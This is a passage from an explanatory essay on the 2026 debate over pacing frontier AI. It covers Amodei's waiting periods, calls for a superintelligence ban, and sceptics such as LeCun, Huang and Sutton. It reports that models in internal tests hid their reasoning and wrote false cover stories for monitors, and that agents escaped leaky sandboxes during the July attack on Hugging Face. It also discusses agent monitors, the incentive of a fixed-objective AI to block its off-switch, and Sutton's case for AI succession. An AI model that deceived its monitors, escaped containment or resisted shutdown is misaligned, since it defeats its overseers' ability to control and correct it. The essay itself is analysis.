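The fifth principle also brings Amodei's position closer to OpenAI's than the contrast between speed and capability suggests. A threshold that a model may not cross without better safeguards is at least a temporary limit on capability, and OpenAI's limits could also rise over time. They still differ in how much they expect of alignment. Amodei's thresholds would probably allow a model that had passed every safety test even if no human could follow its reasoning, while Altman and Brockman's might not.

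### The wait before a model helps to build the next

The fourth principle limits the speed of development most directly. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but could become able to "in the near future". That would be alarming because development could speed up sharply. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The generations would take 180, 90, 45 and 22.5 days, and so on. The total would never exceed 360 days, so in theory a limitless number of generations would fit into a year. Real research would hit other obstacles long before that, such as the time experiments take, but people would have less and less time to check each model.

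A compulsory wait sets a minimum time per generation. Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The table compares these waits. Its last column uses Häggström's assumption, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI would go through six more generations before reaching the capabilities he fears.

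| Wait after training | Most generations possible in a year | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days (lower figure for the law) | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days (upper figure for the law) | 4 | 540 days |

The longer waits would add between twelve and eighteen months, close to the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own rule would add less than three months. These figures are probably too high, because staff could keep improving capabilities with older models during the wait.

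The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presented the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment and a "first small step", and said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. Its safety staff can use a new model immediately, so the delay gives them a short lead over colleagues who work on capabilities.

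### The race to the top

Amodei expects other companies to follow Anthropic's example partly because of an idea he calls the race to the top. He does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He means getting companies to compete on safety, which should work roughly like this:

1. One company adopts a responsible practice, even though it costs something.
2. Some engineers and customers choose that company because of the practice.
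3. Rivals notice that they are losing people they wanted.
4. They adopt the practice too, whether or not their leaders care much about safety.

Safety techniques can spread more directly, since any company can copy a published method. Detailed public risk analyses should also help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

If the theory is right, the practices that spread should be ones that engineers and customers can see and care about. The theory gives less reason to expect a practice that slows a company down to spread, because a rival that refuses to adopt it may build a better model, and better models also attract engineers.

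Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He is describing his own company's success, and he does not name any of the practices, so his account is hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the effect, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he worries that candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. The rivals might still adopt something useful.

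The events of September provide some public evidence for the theory. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, on the day Amodei's essay appeared, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, 17 days after Anthropic made a similar commitment, leading labs signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The timing fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the July incident had frightened everyone. Endorsing a slower pace also requires little of a lab. A rival adopting its own waiting period would be much stronger evidence.

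The theory also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". A new model from the leader shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more on catching up. It can also speed up the leader's own research. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that acceleration with Amodei's calls for restraint. A comparison with the previous year shows how much momentum the leader has to overcome, but it does not show that his calls were insincere, since most of the work must have come before September.

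Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a company could lead on safety while in second place in the race to superintelligence. Amodei partly agrees, but says a company has less influence from that position. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed of development, and nobody has measured either. Amodei points out that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for its principles, but it doesn't show that the industry is safer than it would have been without the company, which the case for leading also requires.

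### Whether the rules would favour large companies

David Sacks objects to the proposed law on behalf of smaller companies. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but he thinks the scheme could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. A $20 million audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up that had raised $30 million.

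The obvious reply to Sacks is that Amodei's principles cover only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei has also repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies, according to an analysis in Lawfare. VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. That may be true, but it does not help Amodei against Sacks, because it is a reason to extend the rules to the companies Sacks wants to protect.

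In October Sacks attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This is a good criticism of a fixed threshold. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, and ordinary start-ups would exceed the threshold. But a law could avoid this by defining the frontier relative to the best current models.

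Sacks had made a broader complaint in September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so if they wanted to slow down, they should. He also accused them of wanting competition law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Amodei had given the cartel accusation some support by writing that coordinated pacing would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is much the same as what a cartel offers its members.

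On liability, however, the November essay responds to Amodei directly. Amodei wrote that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it could afford to pay, and the botnet Amodei imagined could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suing the developer also would not restore control of AI if people had permanently lost it.

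### What the companies stand to gain

Reporters have raised a related suspicion that the warnings are good for business. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, appeared as both companies were preparing to go public and the American midterm elections were approaching. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in warfare.

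An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's record makes it unlikely that it invented its concern to help the share sale, though it could still have chosen to repeat a sincere concern when doing so was profitable.

Anthropic listed its shares in November, and by the week before Amodei's second essay they had fallen below their initial price of $83. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the waiting period and a delay to the next model's training. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors did not regard the measures as expensive.

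The warnings could be true even if they had a commercial motive. Shoker's complaint about priorities could also be fair even if loss of control is a real danger. A commercial motive matters more when judging the proposed remedies, because a company has good reason to prefer rules it already follows and delays that would do it little harm.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years studying manifestos by technology executives, assumes that Amodei is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's sincerity does not qualify him to design the rules for a race his company is winning. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public, and he expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they interfere with its plans.

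Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside its staff, he argues, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in scandal.

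*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments in September to make evaluators compulsory. Under the November principles, outside testers could block a model, and no company could take that power back. METR also published its finding that Anthropic, its host, was speeding up, even though this was awkward for the company.

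But the law does not exist yet. VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after the first essay, and until that changes, Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. A law would not settle the question of pay either. Governments could fund evaluators through a levy on the whole industry, so that no evaluator depended on the company under review, but competing with Anthropic's salaries would still be expensive. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) found that few people trust either the industry or safety advocates from inside it, so evaluators with friends at Anthropic may struggle to reassure the public even if they do the job well.

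### Whether the optimism has an argument behind it

Mowshowitz agrees with much of what Amodei wants from the law, but he objects to the premise that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. He wrote that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". He thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models to improve everyone's behaviour.

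Amodei's argument supports part of the premise. If careful training, inspection and restraint all reduce the chance of losing control, then the risk can be lowered, but not necessarily to a very small level. Skilled mountaineers are safer than beginners on any mountain, yet some mountains still kill a large share of the skilled people who climb them. To show that the risk from AI can become very small, Amodei would need evidence that today's methods will keep working on systems far more capable than the people who inspect them.

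Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are much harder than that. Amodei's best reply is that pacing development would show how hard they are, since each new model gives researchers more to study before they build the next. That works only if the warning signs appear in models that people can still control.

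Häggström doubts that anyone can count on slower development to make control achievable. He compares developers to people driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but he revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He argues that the driver should stop the car at either speed.

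## The view that development should stop until safety is shown

The best-known demand that developers stop predates both of Amodei's essays. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described the statement as aimed at companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta.

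### What the two conditions require

The statement's first condition takes the judgement away from developers. It requires scientists in general to agree that the safeguards are sufficient, whereas under OpenAI's later proposal a company might only have to satisfy itself that they were.

They would also have to agree about what developers will do. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a broad coalition issued in March 2026, repeats the demand but changes "will" to "can". It asks for consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", according to Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. If scientists agreed that a patient team could build it safely in ten years, but the company about to build it planned to take two, that would satisfy the declaration but not the statement.

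The requirement for strong public support could block a system even after scientists had accepted it. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults opposed building superhuman AI for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. If the 30% never changed their minds, support could not exceed 70%, and the statement does not define how much support counts as "strong".

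The statement covers only superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that would far surpass every human at "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" tasks instead, a definition that a system would meet much earlier. This difference hardly mattered in October 2025. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that if superintelligence was years away, as the loudest critics thought, the ban would barely affect anyone until then. The difference matters more now that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks there may be an avalanche of breakthroughs in 2027.

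Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill called *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the ban would be permanent, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, but the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

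### Who signed and who did not

TIME counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The total soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the first half of 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter attracted.

The AI scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates. Other signatories include former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The political coalition is unusually broad, but very few of the prominent signatories build frontier models.

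TIME found one current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, among the statement's signatories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also signed and called the statement "basically common sense" in an exchange that thezvi reproduced. He recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let it be built.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. Neither the press release nor the news reports name Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk or Zuckerberg as signatories. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* noted that the statement's web page quotes Altman and Musk on the dangers of superintelligence, and a hasty reader could mistake these quotations for signatures. Musk had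 signed the 2023 letter while quietly founding his own AI company, so his signature on this statement would not have been very informative.

Both OpenAI signatories have since backed slower development. Gao signed a staff petition in July 2026 and compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kokotajlo's research group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but cannot prevent it. This proposal differs from the statement because 2040 could arrive before anyone has shown that the technology is safe.

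### Why the builder should have to prove it

The signatories gave many reasons, but the main argument for prohibition goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people.
2. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it.
3. Anyone who wants to do something that could harm everyone irreversibly should first show that it is safe.
4. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence until its builders have shown that it is safe.

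Few developers reject the first premise outright. Altman and Brockman have written that even perfect alignment might not keep such a system under control, and Amodei argues that researchers can find good enough methods if they have time. In support of the second premise, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told TIME that once superintelligence exists "the machines are going to be in charge", whether it arrives soon or late. The argument does not depend on a claim that strong, because even a modest chance of permanent failure makes the third premise relevant.

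The third premise is a moral claim, which Russell defended in his comment on the statement. He wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. He added that the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction "according to its developers". Whatever surveys of researchers show about that chance, developers who have publicly warned of extinction cannot easily call the requirement unreasonable. Drug regulation is similar, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown a regulator that the drug is safe. But Russell makes the statement sound milder than it is, because it also calls for scientific consensus and public approval, which drug regulators do not require for each drug.

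Waiting is more valuable when a mistake cannot be reversed. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, and that 20 more years of research would reduce this to 1%. If a future under human control would last a thousand years, waiting would save an expected 90 years of it and lose 20 years of benefits. Waiting is much better on these numbers, but the calculation assumes that the research would succeed. It also treats the benefits as merely delayed, although someone who dies of a curable disease five years into the wait would never receive them.

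Supporters of a ban disagree on how safe a system must be. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". That standard is so high that the ban might never end, since even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives can be misused. Thezvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

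Amodei rejects a pause, and his conditional promise to stop lets Anthropic continue while the evidence is unclear. The statement, by contrast, would prohibit everyone from building superintelligence.

### Staff who want training to stop

Only one current OpenAI employee was prominent among the signatories in 2025, but a year later stopping had more support inside the companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 24 November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, but others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

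The report draws on "more than two dozen sources" familiar with the debates, some from outside the two companies. It does not give the number of employees among them or the number who wanted training to stop. The report is good evidence that the view exists, but the companies have thousands of staff and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so it is a poor guide to how common the view is.

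The sources gave Mills reasons that support the first premise. They said the new models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working.

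A few employees have said similar things under their own names. Cappelletti reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either wonderfully or disastrously, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". At Google DeepMind, the software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

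The companies disputed little of Mills's report. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. VandeHei and Allen wrote that Amodei's November essay confirmed some of the reporting, because he disclosed later releases and a six-week delay to training the next model. The delay confirms that Anthropic's leaders were also worried, but it does not show that they agreed with the staff who wanted to stop.

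Mills also described a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use. This would not satisfy the 2025 statement, which prohibits development as well as release. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Whether anyone can show safety without building

A ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety could block the research they need to reach agreement, if that research requires building the system. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, raised this problem when the statement appeared. In the exchange that thezvi reproduced, he said he would have kept quiet if it had only said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not understand how existing research could proceed under that rule. Kokotajlo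 was surprised, since he had assumed the clause was added to win over people like Ball.

Anthropic has a related argument for continuing to train frontier models. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company argues that staying at the frontier lets it do empirical safety research and gives it a platform to call for regulation.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the statement prohibits only superintelligence, so researchers could go on studying less capable systems. Amodei himself calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight, which suggests that the next discovery does not require a stronger one. Researchers could spend years on the existing models before they ran out of questions.

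The last step, from the strongest permitted system to the first forbidden one, is harder. Engineers can test a small dam and calculate how a large one will behave because they have a theory of materials that holds at both sizes. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, and if Mills's researcher is right that current methods fail once models are smarter than people, success with weaker models would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe. The objection therefore seems partly right, since experiments on permitted systems might never produce a consensus without such a theory. But building the forbidden system anyway would mean testing it on everyone, and the objection is no reason to think that would be safe.

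### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Ball also objected on grounds of enforcement, arguing that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was global coordination. He feared that such coordination would require an organisation with practically unchecked power, which might be worse. OpenAI's leaders similarly wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence might take a global surveillance regime.

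Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to police. His is the stronger argument, because a hidden factory harms the children who work in it, while a single hidden superintelligence could defeat the purpose of the ban. Another participant correctly argued that countries already ban unsafe technologies without a central world power, but most of those bans still work when some people cheat.

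Inspectors could probably enforce a halt to all very large training runs, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. The ban proposed in the statement is narrower, which made the statement easy to sign but makes the ban harder to verify. It allows ordinary AI, which developers train in the same buildings on the same chips, so inspectors would have to work out which runs might produce a superintelligence.

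An imperfectly enforced ban could still be worth having. In the earlier example, a careful developer has a 1% chance of losing control and a careless one has a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to build superintelligence first, and only the first system matters, the overall risk is 10.5%. If a ban stops the careful developer but leaves a one-in-four chance that the careless one cheats and builds superintelligence anyway, the risk falls to 5%. But if the careful developer was certain to be first, the risk without a ban was only 1%, and a ban lowers it only if the chance of successful cheating is below one in twenty. How reliable verification must be therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the leading company.

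The institute's leaders accept that a statement is not a plan. Aguirre told TIME that real change would need regulation, and Tegmark hoped to stigmatise the race until the American government stepped in. In *Statement* (September 2026), Aguirre welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing but asked for practical solutions.

Any such solution would have to include China. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, thinks this is possible because Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. That agreement is an encouraging precedent, but it did not require either country to admit inspectors or give up a technology that it was racing to build.

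## The view that the danger is overstated or that human control need not last

OpenAI's leaders, Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree about what developers should do, but they all believe that AI could escape human control and that this would be terrible. Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, think the danger is remote or that engineers can deal with it as they have with the dangers of other machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, expects AI to take over from people eventually and does not think people should resist.

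Much of this depends on how fast people expect AI to improve. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, described two schools of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). One expects a revolution as big as the internet or the industrial revolution, and so worries about who will share the benefits. The other thinks that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin has medium confidence in his own views and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

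### Why LeCun is not worried

LeCun, who has left Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, said in an interview published on 1 October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, because outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces what people already know. He added that no superhuman system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many fields, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets.

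The exception for software is large. An AI system that understands very little about the physical world could still do great damage by hacking, as Amodei's swarm would. AI developers also produce mostly software, so if AI speeds up that work, progress in software could make progress in other fields less gradual.

The comparison with jets is better, but flying became safe because regulators and manufacturers refused to accept crashes. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people do not tolerate airline crashes "but we do tolerate significant AI failures" (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). LeCun's claim depends on proper standards, which most of the people he criticises are asking for.

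He blames the July attack on Hugging Face on poorly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, calling the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and such incidents "totally preventable". He is probably right that better engineering would have stopped this attack. But Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher named the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. If a leading company cannot reliably contain today's agents, that is a reason to worry about stronger ones.

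The events of the summer do not seem to have changed LeCun's mind. He had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and by October he was calling Amodei "deluded" and the warnings "incredibly destructive". Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, has grown more worried about AI. In mid-September he said that humanity was "losing control" of it and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

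### Objectives with guardrails

LeCun expects machines to surpass people one day, so he also has a proposal for keeping them safe. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has since called the approach objective-driven AI. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. LeCun's system would plan before it acted:

1. It observes the current state of the world.
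2. It considers a possible sequence of actions.
3. A world model, the part of the system that predicts consequences, estimates what would happen.
4. The system gives the predicted outcome a cost.
5. It repeats this for other sequences and carries out the cheapest one.

Designers would build safety into the cost. In simplified form:

total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking each guardrail

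Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table. Carrying the plates past a toddler takes two minutes but endangers the child, while going around takes five. If the robot assigns a penalty of 1 for each minute and 50 for endangering a person, the shorter route totals 52 and the longer one 5, so it goes around. A user could not talk it out of this, because it would calculate the penalty for endangering people every time it planned. By contrast, developers fine-tune language models to refuse dangerous requests, but clever wording can sometimes get past that training.

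The standard objection comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine with a fixed objective pursues what its designers wrote down, which may not be what they meant, just as King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. A robot told to clear a table might find that throwing the plates out of the window takes one minute and endangers nobody, so an objective that counts only minutes and danger would give this plan a penalty of 1. Its designers could add a guardrail for plates, but a more capable system would consider more plans and find more gaps. A robot cannot clear the table once someone has turned it off, so unless a guardrail covers the off-switch, the plan with the lowest penalty may include stopping people from reaching it.

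LeCun has answered that engineers would improve the guardrails as they found faults, the way they did with jet engines. That is reasonable for a household robot, but less reassuring for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time a guardrail failed, or that had a reason to stop engineers from fixing the guardrail. Russell would instead leave the machine unsure of what people want, which gives it a reason to ask permission and accept correction.

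LeCun's account of the July attack illustrates the problem, since he says the agents did exactly what people had asked. Those agents lacked the kind of guardrails he proposes, so the attack does not show that such guardrails would fail. But the claim that they would work is a prediction, because nobody has yet built a highly capable system with them.

### Huang's zero

Huang has been the most prominent business leader to reject the warnings. The table lists his main statements from July through September 2026.

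| Date | Occasion | What Huang said |
|---|---|---|
| July | Interview with Axios | The idea that AI would end humanity is "complete nonsense" |
| Early September | G20 event | Governments should regulate actual harm, not "hypothetical, theoretical harm" |
| Mid-September | All-In Summit | Companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control |
| 18 September | CBS News excerpt | There is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 |
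| 23 September | The Ezra Klein Show | A 10% chance of catastrophe is "not grounded on science" |
| 28 September | Nvidia product launch | Society will gain AI's full benefits only "if we solve AI safety" |

Jensen Huang had already dismissed extinction in July, and the summit took place only days before his CBS interview. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, nevertheless presents the CBS remark as a hardening of his position over several weeks. His advice about speed did change. At the summit he allowed for a pause, but on CBS he said the industry should go as fast as it can regardless of anyone else. In the same interview he said that compromising safety "can't happen" and that companies should not go "faster than we should", according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

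Huang is right that the usual estimates lack a scientific basis. Ezra Klein had asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) points out that Hinton himself calls such figures a "wild guess". But if nobody has enough evidence to calculate the chance, Huang does not have enough to put it at zero. His claim is also narrow, because someone could be certain that the world will survive 2030 and still expect people to lose control of AI in 2035, or to lose it sooner without the world ending.

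Huang compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. This happened partly because each crash killed only a few people and others could learn from it. Governments also passed new laws requiring seat belts and crash tests. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, Huang would rather rely on existing laws than new AI regulation. The history of car safety gives little support to that preference.

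Nvidia's new safety product is a better argument for his view. One part, OpenShell, confines AI agents to isolated environments and restricts their access to files, networks and passwords. Another, Sentry, runs on separate processors, monitors the agents, and can stop one within milliseconds if it tries to leave its environment. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the July breach if frontier labs had used it when testing their models. Nvidia is selling the product, but putting the monitor on separate hardware is sensible because an agent that takes over its own machine does not automatically take over the monitor. The product would not help prevent a gradual loss of control, in which officials give AI systems more authority than they can later take back.

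Huang suspects that the people who warn about AI have "ulterior reasons". The same suspicion applies to him, since fast development sells chips. But Hong notes that fear of rogue agents would also sell chips, because security systems need them.

### AI as a normal technology

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher and professor emeritus at Berkeley, rejects the terms of the debate. In an interview published on 4 October 2026 (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and described the summer as "totally frustrating". Jordan studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon, and sees the important questions as those about markets and the people who use the products. He warned against the hype in 2019 and has not changed his mind. He thinks far-fetched ideas are harmless as a side discussion, but damage technology and discourage young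 people when they dominate public debate.

Part of his case is that many of the anxious young people at AI companies are not really engineers and have never built products for ordinary customers. That may be true of some of them, but it does not describe Hinton, Bengio or OpenAI's chief scientist, who are also worried.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power until people connect it to things that matter, and they expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories had to rearrange their machinery and retrain their workers before electric motors made them much more productive. In the meantime, they argue, people can use audits, monitoring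 and limits on what each system may access, as they already do with other complicated machinery, without first solving the alignment of a superintelligence.

This argument is good for hospitals and government departments, which change slowly, but weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own products at once. Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by the rest of society gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote more than a year before that attack, which makes their advice about monitoring and restricted access look stronger and their expectation that there will be plenty of time look weaker.

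None of these people defends building a system that nobody can control. Huang told companies to pause if they felt out of control, which is close to the principle that OpenAI's leaders want every frontier lab to adopt. He and the others do not believe that the condition applies yet.

### Sutton's case for succession

Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which every frontier company now uses. He thinks AI will eventually succeed humanity as the main power in the world. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued for this in four steps:

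1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI, and he thinks this should make people proud. In his view, the universe is moving from life, which copies itself without understanding how it works, to minds designed by other minds, and people can choose whether to see those minds as strangers or as their offspring. He had made a similar argument in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, where he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

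The first step proves less than Sutton needs, since the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost no view of how to run the world but still agreed to cap their missiles. The fourth step is doubtful as a general rule, because the most intelligent people do not usually run countries, and Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here too. It is more plausible under competition, where a company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose to one that did not. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon observed that organisations that gave more of themselves to machines have tended to succeed.

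Even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that people should welcome it or speed it up. Everybody dies eventually, but doctors still treat their patients. Sutton's argument includes no date, so it is compatible with a delay of several centuries.

The comparison with offspring is more appealing. Parents do not expect to control their children forever, and most would think it wrong to try. But parents know that their children can suffer and be happy, and nobody knows this about AI. If machines that felt nothing replaced people, the world might be left with great intelligence and nobody to enjoy it. A developer who built humanity's successor would also be choosing for everyone, not just for their own family as parents do.

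### Page, Musk and other voices

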